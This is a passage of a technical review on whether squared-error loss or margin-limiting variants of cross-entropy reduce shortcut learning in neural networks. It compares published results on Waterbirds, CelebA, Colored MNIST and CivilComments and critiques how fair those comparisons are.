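Lim and colleagues also measured availability, Hermann and colleagues' term for how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. Hermann and colleagues controlled availability directly by generating inputs from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and giving the shortcut a larger scale to make it more available. In one set of experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was larger in deeper networks. In separate tests, nonlinear hidden units also increased the bias.

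They found the same preference in images that contained a coloured circle and a coloured square. A ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape was larger, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide to the label. Their theory treats a wide network as kernel regression, which is a least-squares fit, and finds the bias in ReLU networks but not in linear ones. This is another reason to expect some shortcut reliance under squared error. The calculation assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues drop that assumption, which is why they find a bias in linear networks too.

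To measure availability in existing datasets, Lim and colleagues defined it through the neural tangent kernel:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖).

Here g is a list of ±1 labels for 500 training images, K is the kernel on those images at the current stage of training, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Availability is high when the labels lie along the kernel's leading directions, which the network learns fastest. In the earlier worked example, where the shortcut has scale 10 and the core feature has scale 1, availability is 1.00 for the shortcut and 0.65 for the core feature.

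The table gives the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label, after 1,000 training steps and over five runs.

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | Patched MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0153 ± 0.045 | 0.0203 ± 0.0162 | 0.0977 ± 0.0129 | 0.0160 ± 0.0061 |
| Squared error | 0.0182 ± 0.0079 | 0.0258 ± 0.0086 | 0.0832 ± 0.0040 | 0.0121 ± 0.0048 |
| Spectral decoupling | 0.0182 ± 0.0064 | 0.0164 ± 0.0057 | 0.0728 ± 0.0220 | 0.0140 ± 0.0040 |

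All twelve averages are positive, so the shortcut label was the more available one under every loss. The differences between losses are small and have no consistent direction. Squared error has a smaller gap than cross-entropy on the digits but a larger one on the photographs.

For Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the average gap is 0.0153 with an uncertainty of 0.045, which would make it indistinguishable from zero, yet Lim and colleagues write that the shortcut label was consistently ahead. If the gap were positive in all five runs, its standard deviation could not exceed about 0.034. So if the uncertainty is a standard deviation, either the gap was negative in at least one run or the figure is a misprint, perhaps for 0.0045.

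A more serious problem is that availability does not measure reliance. In the worked example, the kernel never changes, so the availability gap between the shortcut and the core feature is 0.35 at every step under both losses. Yet training with squared error ends with no weight on the shortcut. Availability describes what a network tends to learn first, and theory already predicts that this is the same under both losses. Timing also makes the comparison harder, because a thousand steps amount to about 26 passes through Waterbirds but less than one through CelebA.

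On the photographs, the gap may come from class imbalance rather than the shortcut. Most labels in both datasets are −1, and relabelling waterbirds on land or blond men as −1 makes the labels more uniform. If the kernel's leading direction is close to constant, meaning that a training step moves the outputs for all images together, more uniform labels have higher availability. In the extreme case where this direction accounts for the whole kernel, availability is the square of the average label, and the imbalance alone would produce gaps of about 0.026 on Waterbirds and 0.024 on CelebA, at least as large as nearly all the measured ones. Both digit datasets have balanced classes, so this explanation does not apply to them.

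Lim and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The network first learned to call every bird a landbird. The label based purely on background had lower availability than the true label throughout, but the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background label.

### A boundary in two dimensions

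The two losses gave visibly different results in another test. Lim and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate classes made up of four clusters of points in a plane, where the clusters on the horizontal axis represented the shortcut. As their theory predicts, penalizing the logits did not move the decision boundary learned with squared error, while a penalty with a coefficient of 1.0 moved the cross-entropy boundary to match it.

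Without the penalty, cross-entropy and squared error produced different decision boundaries. Lim and colleagues show these boundaries but give no error rates for the minority clusters, so the test supports their claim about spectral decoupling but doesn't establish which loss made the network rely more on the shortcut. The test also suggests that the coefficient of 0.1 in the image experiments was too small to test the strong-penalty case in their theory.

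### Whether the comparison was fair

Comparing losses under identical settings may be unfair. Lim and colleagues define squared error with a factor of one half, so at a logit of zero its gradient is twice that of cross-entropy, and at the same learning rate the network initially changes twice as fast. *Cut Your Losses with Squentropy* proposes adding the two kinds of loss together. It lists one advantage over squared error as usually being able to reuse the learning rate and other settings chosen for cross-entropy, which implies that squared error often needs its own. Tuning alone can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by tens of points, so an experiment that tries only one setting per loss can't rule out that either loss would do better with another.

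The length of training also matters, because squared error's guarantee in the linear theory applies only to an exact fit. With 4,795 photographs in batches of 128, 200 passes through Waterbirds take about 7,600 steps, compared with about 165,000 for CelebA. Lim and colleagues plot test accuracy and availability but not training loss, so the results on Waterbirds might be similar because training stopped before the two losses began to produce different results. That explanation is less convincing for CelebA, where training was much longer.

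Starting from pretrained weights had a clearer effect than the choice of loss. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with cross-entropy to distinguish dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch mostly classified the animals by whether they were dark, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, mostly classified them by species. The Waterbirds and CelebA comparisons used pretrained networks, so their results may not carry over to training from scratch.

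These objections don't undermine Lim and colleagues' main conclusion that shortcut learning can occur without the max-margin bias, because networks trained with squared error also rely on shortcuts. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the two losses produce the same amount of reliance.

### Experiments that stop short of a swap

No other experiment covered here trains networks on the same class labels with both plain losses and reports worst-group or reversed-shortcut accuracy for each. Most controlled studies of shortcut learning use only cross-entropy, even when squared error would be easy to add.

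In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built a dataset that would suit such a comparison. Each input is a list of values that are +1 or −1. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten of these values. The shortcut is the product of only four others, so it is easier to learn. The two agree on 90% of training examples. Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with cross-entropy on fresh examples at every step, and tested it on data in which the shortcut was uninformative.

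Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations delayed learning of the core feature. Correlation strength had little effect below a threshold, above which the delay grew sharply. Even when the shortcut and core feature agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but it also retained the shortcut. Separate groups of hidden units encoded the two features, and the output weights on the shortcut units stayed roughly constant after the network learned the core feature.

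In the linear theory, cross-entropy leaves a similar fixed weight on the shortcut, whereas squared error removes it. Repeating the experiment with squared error would show whether this difference also exists in a nonlinear network. Qiu and colleagues have published the code for the datasets.

Regression experiments are closer to a test of squared error, but they don't include a comparison with cross-entropy. *Neural Redshift* (2024) uses a variant of Colored MNIST in which the target is a number between 0 and 1, proportional to both the value of the digit and the intensity of a coloured band beside it. Networks with a bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. Changing the scale of the activations changed this preference, and networks relied on the digit most at an intermediate scale. Colour and digit fit the training targets equally well, so the experiment tests which feature a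 network prefers when no training example contradicts either one.

The activation function can also change which feature a classifier uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. A standard ReLU network was prone to shortcut learning. Activation functions learned for the purpose steered the network towards either half of the image, but they did not eliminate shortcut learning. Gradient descent alone therefore does not determine the preference for a shortcut, and other parts of the training setup could matter even if experiments found no effect of the loss.

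### Evidence from language models

Language-model developers face a similar choice of loss when they train reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The Bradley–Terry method uses a form of cross-entropy to predict which of two answers a person preferred, while regression predicts numerical ratings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on two datasets with the same underlying answers, and regression did better by a large margin. But the annotations also differed, and the preference data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. The comparison measured benchmark scores, not reliance on a shortcut.

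In a 2026 experiment that tested shortcut preferences directly, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two classes when two features always coincided. For example, one class contained code with Spanish text and the other contained English prose. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. They used 663 pairs of features, drawn from 37, and trained on each pair with the correlation in both directions.

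A single strength score for each feature predicted most of the outcomes. When the researchers left out one pair of features and estimated the scores from the remaining pairs, the feature with the higher estimated score won in the omitted pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

The ranking stayed largely the same under other training objectives. When the researchers trained a reward model on preferences in which quality correlated with style, the style features that had won the classification contests also dominated the reward model. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On well-separated pairs, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning produced the same winners. DPO scored +0.80 and ordinary fine-tuning +0.81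 on a scale from −1 to +1 that measures how consistently the model's behaviour followed the winning feature. These checks used an earlier set of 21 features.

The researchers report that an AI system ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. Fine-tuning was also unstable when features were nearly tied, and in about 40% of those runs the model gave the same answer to almost every passage.

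The agreement between objectives is limited evidence about the choice between cross-entropy and squared error. DPO and the usual reward-model loss both apply the logistic function to a difference between two scores, so their gradients fade at large margins, as those of cross-entropy do. A further check used regression to fit a single numerical output and found largely the same winners. The description doesn't specify whether the regression used squared error. If it did, this check would be the closest thing to a loss swap in these experiments.

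Even then, the main experiments would test only which feature the model prefers when both fit the training data perfectly. Squared error's possible advantage in the linear theory comes from how it treats examples that contradict the shortcut. The researchers did add such counterexamples in a separate test, and found that their number mattered rather than their fraction of the training set. This fits the max-margin account, in which memorizing more exceptions requires a larger weight norm. But the same is true of minimum-norm interpolation, so the result does not favour either loss.

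## Experiments with cross-entropy losses that limit confidence

Researchers have modified cross-entropy far more often than they have replaced it. Like squared error, several of the modified losses increase once the margin in favor of the right answer grows past a certain point. If networks rely on shortcuts because cross-entropy always decreases as the margin grows, these losses should reduce that reliance, and so should squared error. This evidence about squared error is indirect, but researchers tested the modified losses on the standard benchmarks and reported worst-group accuracy, which they did not do when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error.

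### Where each loss is lowest

The table compares the four margin control losses of Puli and colleagues, which include spectral decoupling, with the two plain losses. Here m is the margin yf, ℓ(m) is the cross-entropy log(1 + exp(−m)), and σ(x) is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The user chooses the constants λ, T and u.

| Loss | Formula | Lowest at a margin of | For very large margins |
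|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ℓ(m) | no finite value | keeps falling |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λm² | 1.18 if λ = 0.1 | rises quadratically |
| Log penalty | ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + m²) | 2.65 if λ = 0.1 | rises logarithmically |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) up to u, then ℓ(2u − m) | u | rises in a straight line |
| σ-damp | ℓ(m(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.278T | levels off at 0.69 |
| Squared error | (1 − m)² | 1 | rises quadratically |

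σ-stitch is ordinary cross-entropy up to the margin u and its mirror image after that. σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and applies cross-entropy to the product. The product peaks at 0.278T, when the margin itself is 1.278T. In their main text, Puli and colleagues give 0.278T as the best margin, but this is the value of the product. The version in their experiments uses the factor 1.278.

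Some of these losses are closer to squared error than others. Spectral decoupling penalizes very large margins quadratically, and in a linear model it turns into squared error as λ grows. σ-damp hardly penalizes very large margins, because its loss levels off there at the same value it has at a margin of zero.

The losses also weight mistakes differently. Under squared error, the gradient for an example with a margin of −3 is four times as large as for one with a margin of 0. The ratio is 1.9 under cross-entropy and 3.1 under spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1. A network that relies on a shortcut makes many such mistakes on the minority group, so a result for one of the other losses may not hold for squared error.

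### Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on the original, noisy Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than digit shape in training but is usually wrong at test. They averaged the accuracies over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
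| Cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization, the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset, requires information about which part of the training data each image came from. Spectral decoupling did about as well without that information.

The penalized network still used colour. Pezeshki and colleagues tested the trained networks on images with either the colour or the digit removed. On images with colour but no digit, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both followed the colour. (The network trained with invariant risk minimization scored 49.6%, so it ignored colour.) But the penalized network was less confident. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero for complete certainty, was 0.41 with spectral decoupling and 0.00 with plain cross-entropy. If the paper measures entropy in natural units, 0.41 corresponds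 to a confidence of about 86%, close to colour's reliability of 85% in training. When the digit was also present, it could outweigh the colour in the penalized network but usually not in the unpenalized one.

This fits the idea that limiting confidence in one feature leaves room for others. But the penalty can't change which class the ideal classifier chooses. Let η be the probability that the label is +1, and write the penalty as (c/2)f². The best logit f then satisfies

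σ(f) + cf = η.

The left side equals 0.5 at f = 0 and rises with f, so the solution is positive exactly when η is above 0.5, whatever the value of c. With or without the penalty, the ideal classifier for these training data follows colour and has 10% test accuracy. The penalized network did much better on the test set because it was far from that ideal. Its training accuracy was 70%, whereas following colour alone would have given 85%.

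The result therefore depends on how training was set up and where it ended, and Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test environment. They did this for every method and say that the results show only how much the penalty can control what a network learns. The settings they selected switched the penalty on at step 450, which is also when ordinary overfitting began, so they suggest that one might find the right moment without test data. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.00002, and at that value, according to the published formula, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 8.7, which makes this a poor substitute for squared error.

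### CelebA and its four settings

Spectral decoupling produced an equally large gain on CelebA, where Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognize blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels during training, reached 87.8% on the worst group.

This experiment used the version of the penalty with a separate target γ for each class, (λ/2)(f − γ)². The strength λ also differed by class. For people without blond hair, λ was 0.088 and γ was 0.44; for people with blond hair, λ was 0.012 and γ was 2.5. They chose these four values to maximize worst-group accuracy. They treated the classes separately because one outnumbered the other by 5.65 to 1, and they report that this version seemed to work better than the plain penalty.

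With a single logit, these settings put the lowest loss for a blond example at a margin of about 4.0. For an example without blond hair, the loss is lowest at a margin between 1.5 and 2, depending on whether 0.44 is a target for the logit or for the margin. The best margin is therefore more than twice as large for the rarer class. This difference counteracts class imbalance as well as any shortcut, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

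The fall in average accuracy points to class imbalance. Blond men are less than 1% of the images, so a gain of 43 percentage points for them adds less than half a point to the average. Since the average fell by three points, the network must have become less accurate on a larger group, most likely people without blond hair, who make up 85% of the training images. A network that simply predicted "blond" more often would show the same pattern.

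### Three benchmarks, with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues compared all four margin control losses with plain cross-entropy on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and the language model BERT on CivilComments. They selected the hyperparameters and stopping point on validation data, once by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and once by the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which doesn't. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over two random seeds, first for selection with group labels and then without.

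| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every margin control loss beat cross-entropy on every dataset, in both comparisons. With group labels, spectral decoupling gained between 8.6 and 9.8 percentage points. On most of the datasets, margin control losses also matched or beat Just Train Twice, which trains one network to find difficult examples and a second network that gives those examples more weight. On Waterbirds, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took about six minutes with Just Train Twice and one minute with margin control.

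Two seeds are very few, especially on CelebA, where plain cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. One of its two runs must therefore have scored at least 79%, close to the average for spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the differences between spectral decoupling and cross-entropy are much larger than the variation between seeds.

CelebA also has label noise, which limits the accuracy that any loss can reach. Puli and colleagues trained a network with σ-damp on a version of the dataset with equal group sizes, which removes the shortcut. The network reached 89% accuracy on its worst group, and many of the images it appeared to get wrong were mislabelled.

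### How much of the gain is tuning

Plain cross-entropy can do much better on CelebA than the 40.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues started from. Idrissi and colleagues, a group that includes Pezeshki, tuned it more thoroughly and reached 79.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. That is 92% of the way from 40.4% to 83.2%, without any change to the loss. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the original gain came from tuning, but the loss probably accounts for only a small part of that gain.

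On Waterbirds, their tuned cross-entropy scored 85.5%, higher than any margin control loss in the study by Puli and colleagues. Their search covered batch sizes from 2 to 128 and up to 360 epochs of training, and the best configuration used batches of four and stopped after about 257 epochs. Puli and colleagues used batches of 128 and at most 100 epochs. Spectral decoupling did better than cross-entropy with those settings, but we don't know whether it still would with small batches and longer training.

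The hyperparameter search in Puli and colleagues also favoured the new losses. Cross-entropy had eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Spectral decoupling had the same eight, and on the photographs each was combined with up to twelve pairs of class targets. This gave spectral decoupling as many as 96 configurations, and so more chances to get a good score.

Other results for plain training are much lower. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, kept four pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new last layer. With plain training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the network and dataset. A ResNet-50 reached 51.0% on Waterbirds and 41.6% on CelebA, compared with published figures of 72.6% and 47.2%. They attribute the gaps partly to their deliberately simple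 training setup. Training the whole network didn't help, with accuracies of 51.6% and 39.6%. A ten-point gain is small compared with this variation.

The best method may also depend on the dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) proposes three requirements for a useful benchmark: ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different worst-group scores, and the results should agree with those of other tests of the same thing (convergent validity). Results from Puli and colleagues raise doubts about whether CelebA and Waterbirds meet the third requirement. A method called Correct-n-Contrast beat cross-entropy by eight points on CelebA but was almost three points worse on Waterbirds. Puli and colleagues attribute this partly to the method's need for unusually strong weight decay on Waterbirds. Even so, a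 gain on one of these datasets is weak evidence of a general reduction in shortcut reliance.

The difference on CivilComments is harder to explain by tuning. Idrissi and colleagues reached 61.3% with plain cross-entropy, close to the 60.1% that Puli and colleagues reported and far below the 69.9% from spectral decoupling.

### How much is class balance

Puli and colleagues used separate settings for the two classes in their benchmark experiments, as Pezeshki and colleagues did in their CelebA experiment. One class makes up more than 75% of each benchmark dataset, and Puli and colleagues feared that limiting all the margins with the same settings could lead a network to predict the common class for everything.

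These settings can act much like class weights. In σ-stitch, each class has its own factor T, which multiplies the margin inside the loss, so the gradient at a logit of zero is proportional to T. Puli and colleagues always made T larger for the class labelled +1, which is the rarer one in the usual coding of these datasets. Their options for T gave this class 2 to 12 times the gradient of the other. For σ-damp, the ratio was 2 to 4. In spectral decoupling, the class targets for the photographs put the lowest loss at a margin of 0.7 to 1.7 for the common class and 1.7 to 3.2 for the rare one.

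Plain cross-entropy had no such adjustment in this study. Idrissi and colleagues tested the effect of adding one by sampling both classes equally often during training, using ordinary cross-entropy and no group labels in the training data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Puli and colleagues | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Spectral decoupling, Puli and colleagues | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
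| Cross-entropy, Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 85.5 | 61.3 |
| The same with balanced classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 67.5 |

On CelebA, balancing the classes gave 82.9%, almost the same as the best margin control loss and the 83.2% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported. On CivilComments, it added 6.2 points, so class balance could account for more than half of spectral decoupling's advantage there. The remaining 2.4-point gap is between two studies with different settings.

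Class balancing can itself reduce reliance on a shortcut, so the gains are weaker evidence that limiting the margins produced them. The gains also may not carry over to squared error with its usual targets of +1 and −1, because that loss treats both classes alike.

### Large learning rates and weight decay

Puli and colleagues explain the success of tuned cross-entropy differently. They argue that a large learning rate and strong weight decay make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing. On this view, tuning is a form of margin control, so the high scores support their theory.

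Their evidence comes from the CelebA training curves. The run with the larger learning rate and stronger weight decay reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, 20 points more than the other run they show. Its best checkpoint was from epoch 13, when the loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. If all examples had the same margin, this loss would correspond to a margin of about 0.7. In the other run, the loss was higher on the minority than on the majority.

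The theory predicts small, similar margins, but finding them doesn't show what caused the improvement. Any network that handles the minority well will tend to have similar losses on both groups. The curves also don't separate the effects of learning rate, weight decay and early stopping. In the linear simulation by the same authors, moderate weight decay helped little and strong weight decay increased reliance on the shortcut, so weight decay can't be a general remedy.

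The hyperparameters that worked best for Idrissi and colleagues support the explanation on only one of the three datasets. On CelebA, the five best configurations for plain cross-entropy all used a weight decay of 0.1. The best configuration used 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CivilComments, the smallest value they tried. Small batches make training noisier and might also limit margins, but nobody measured the margins in these runs.

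Puli and colleagues have good evidence that their losses need less tuning. On CelebA, all four losses exceeded 70% worst-group accuracy with each of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while cross-entropy exceeded 60% with only two. However, they used group labels to choose the class-specific settings again for each combination, which may explain some of this stability.

If their explanation is right, careful tuning would already give cross-entropy much of the benefit of limited margins, so switching to squared error would improve less on a well-tuned baseline than on a poorly tuned one.

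### Tests outside the shortcut benchmarks

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on small photographs with tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on the altered images from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on normal images stayed at about 93%. But a network can resist such changes and still rely on the background.

*Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* applies the penalty to a more practical problem, since medical imaging networks often fail on data from another hospital. The paper gives the example of a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgical margins with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40 percentage points in external validation. Data from a hospital that played no part in training or tuning would be a fairer test than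 Colored MNIST, but the results would be harder to interpret because hospitals differ in many ways at once. The paper notes that even small differences in sharpness between two scanners can degrade a network considerably. A better score at a new hospital could therefore reflect either less reliance on a shortcut or more tolerance of blurred images.

### Why the direct swap found no difference

Lim and colleagues found nearly the same test accuracy with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling. This seems to contradict the gains above, but the experiments differed in several ways.

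The most important difference is the measure, because Lim and colleagues reported only average accuracy for each loss. Given those averages, accuracy on waterbirds on land could have differed between the losses by up to nine points, close to the 9.7 points that spectral decoupling gained in the study by Puli and colleagues. Accuracy on blond men could have differed by up to about twelve points, and the gain in the other study was 8.6. The two sets of results are therefore nearly compatible, although those from Lim and colleagues provide no evidence of a gain.

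The 43-point gain that Pezeshki and colleagues found on CelebA is too large to fit the other results. It came with a three-point drop in average accuracy, which Lim and colleagues did not see. Lim and colleagues used a version of spectral decoupling without class-specific targets, so it lacked a built-in correction for class imbalance, which their networks seem to have needed. In their results by group, the network missed 17% of blond women, whose gender agrees with the shortcut, as well as 60% of blond men. Their penalty was also weaker than that of Puli and colleagues. Both studies used a coefficient of 0.1, but Lim and colleagues divided the penalty by two, so their loss is lowest at a margin of 1.63 instead of 1.18.

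Another difference is that Lim and colleagues kept the settings fixed, whereas Puli and colleagues searched many configurations and kept the epoch with the best validation score. Idrissi and colleagues found that, for plain cross-entropy, giving up early stopping and strong weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.4 points on average across four datasets. Choosing configurations without group labels lowered it by 15.6 points. Either effect is about as large as, or larger than, the gains from margin control.

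To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to train with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling, each with and without class balancing, and try the same number of configurations for each. If squared error and spectral decoupling still did better than cross-entropy with balanced classes, the likely reason would be that they limit the margins.

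## Comparisons of the two losses that did not measure shortcuts

Most researchers who compared cross-entropy with squared error were interested in accuracy, not shortcuts. Their experiments are larger and more varied than the direct swap by Lim and colleagues. They can show whether the two losses lead to different features or different behaviour on new data, but not whether a shortcut caused the difference, because nobody identified a shortcut in the training data and then removed its correlation with the label. Ordinary test accuracy could even rise if a loss made a network rely more on a shortcut such as the image background, because the background still predicts the label in test data that resemble the training data.

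### Accuracy on class labels

Hui and Belkin compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. Squared error matched or outperformed cross-entropy on 22 of them, including 12 of 14 language tasks and 7 of 8 speech tasks. Most of the differences were small. In one of the largest, a recurrent network that judged whether two sentences mean the same thing scored 73.2% with squared error and 69.4% with cross-entropy. An image network called EfficientNet did better with cross-entropy, scoring 77.0% on ImageNet compared with 74.6% with squared error.

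Hui and Belkin took the architectures and most settings from earlier papers, which had tuned them for cross-entropy, and made three changes for squared error:

- They raised the learning rate.
- They removed the softmax, the final step that turns logits into probabilities, because it seemed to hinder training.
- On most tasks with 42 or more classes, they rescaled the loss.

With C classes, the rescaled loss for an example of class c is

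(1/C) × [k(f_c − M)² + Σ_{i≠c} f_i²],

where f_i is the logit for class i. Plain squared error has k = M = 1. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used k = 15 and M = 30. Without rescaling, 999 of the 1,000 targets are zero, so a network that outputs zeros everywhere already has a very low loss. Rescaling makes the initial gradient on the correct logit 450 times as large. In a linear model that fits every target exactly, neither constant would change the final classifier, since k only reweights the errors and M only scales the weights. In practice they change the path of training.

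Squared error needed a higher learning rate in this study, so the single rate that Lim and colleagues used for every loss may have been too low for squared error. However, the two studies scale the loss differently.

Four of the language datasets have only two classes, like most shortcut benchmarks. When Hui and Belkin fine-tuned BERT on them, squared error was 1.7 points better on the smallest dataset and within 0.1 points of cross-entropy on the other three. Even with averages this close, the two losses could still differ greatly on a small minority group.

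Pezeshki and colleagues based their starvation conjecture on this comparison, but it used standard benchmarks, with no deliberate difference between training and test data. Its closest result to a measure of robustness was that accuracy varied less across random initializations with squared error than with cross-entropy on 21 of the 28 tasks.

A later loss called squentropy combines the two. For an example of class c, with predicted probability p_c, it is

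−log p_c + (1/(C − 1)) × Σ_{i≠c} f_i².

*Cut Your Losses with Squentropy* tests a loss that adds the average squared logit of the incorrect classes to cross-entropy. Squentropy had the best or joint best accuracy on 24 of 34 tasks. It also beat cross-entropy on 94 of 121 tabular datasets, most of them small. These results are weak evidence about the effect of limiting confidence, because squentropy holds the incorrect logits near zero but keeps falling as the correct logit grows. The margin therefore has no upper limit, as with plain cross-entropy.

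The same paper compares how well each network's confidence matches its accuracy, and networks trained with squared error often look extremely underconfident. On handwritten digits, their accuracy was 97.7%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 75 percentage points. Nearly all of this gap comes from using softmax to compute confidence. A perfect fit gives the correct class a logit of 1 and the nine others 0. Softmax turns these into a confidence of e/(e + 9), or 23%, which is about 75 points below the accuracy. Multiplying all the logits by ten would remove most of the gap without changing any predicted class, so low confidence measured this way doesn't show that a network relies less on a shortcut.

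### Features for new tasks

The two losses produce very different features in the last layers of a network. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine objectives. They then kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for each of eight other image datasets of subjects such as food, cars and flowers.

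One of the nine objectives is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared logits, which is the spectral decoupling formula extended to 1,000 logits. The penalty was much weaker than in the shortcut experiments on photographs, with coefficients between 0.00005 and 0.0008 in the final search, compared with 0.1 in the direct swap. Kornblith and colleagues tuned squared error themselves and chose k = 9 and M = 60. The transfer accuracies in the table are averages over the eight datasets.

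| Measure | Cross-entropy | With logit penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Transfer accuracy, network fixed | 76.0% | 70.6% | 48.3% |
| Transfer accuracy, whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| Class separation | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Every alternative except squared error was significantly more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet, but cross-entropy gave the best fixed features for most of the new tasks. Squared error gave by far the worst features, reaching 15.3% accuracy on the dataset of car models, compared with 60.3% for cross-entropy.

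Kornblith and colleagues explain this by class separation, which is

1 − (average distance within classes)/(average distance overall).

Kornblith and colleagues measure distance by the angle between two images' feature vectors. A class separation of 1 would mean that all images of a class have feature vectors pointing in the same direction. Networks trained with squared error come close to this, so their last layer retains little about how images of the same class differ. Those differences don't help distinguish the original classes but can matter for a new task. When Kornblith and colleagues instead trained a new classifier for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 images, features with high class separation did better than those from plain cross-entropy.

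High class separation doesn't show that a network ignores the background, even when the background varies within a class. A network that relies on a shortcut can memorize its few training waterbirds on land, give all its training waterbirds similar features, and still misclassify new ones on land. The transfer results also count against this interpretation. If squared error mainly removed information about backgrounds, its features should fall furthest behind cross-entropy's at recognizing scenes. They retained about two thirds of cross-entropy's accuracy on a scene dataset (39.9% against 62.0%) but only a quarter on cars, so the loss of information seems to be general.

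The results fit poorly with the starvation conjecture, because if squared error led networks to learn more features, we might expect better transfer. The conjecture could still be true of features that help predict the training label, since transfer depends largely on features that don't help predict it.

Kornblith and colleagues compared hidden features across networks trained with different objectives and found consistent differences only in roughly the last third of the layers. These differences almost disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network, probably because fine-tuning changes those layers a great deal. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that shortcut learning happens throughout a network, so a change confined to the last layers may not remove it.

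Kornblith and colleagues also tested the networks on altered versions of ImageNet with the same classes, including drawings and paintings. These tests are the closest the study comes to measuring shortcuts, because drawings and paintings lack many of the textures and backgrounds of photographs.

| Test set | Cross-entropy | With logit penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 65.0% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
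| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 2.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 21.8% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 36.8% | 38.1% | 36.3% |

Squared error was slightly better than cross-entropy on drawings and slightly worse on other renditions. The logit penalty helped on all four sets, but by less than two points. Puli and colleagues reported gains of eight to ten points in worst-group accuracy for spectral decoupling, and the much weaker penalty here may be one reason for the difference. The gain on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret because its creators selected photographs that an existing ResNet-50 misclassified, so any change that leads to different mistakes should improve accuracy.

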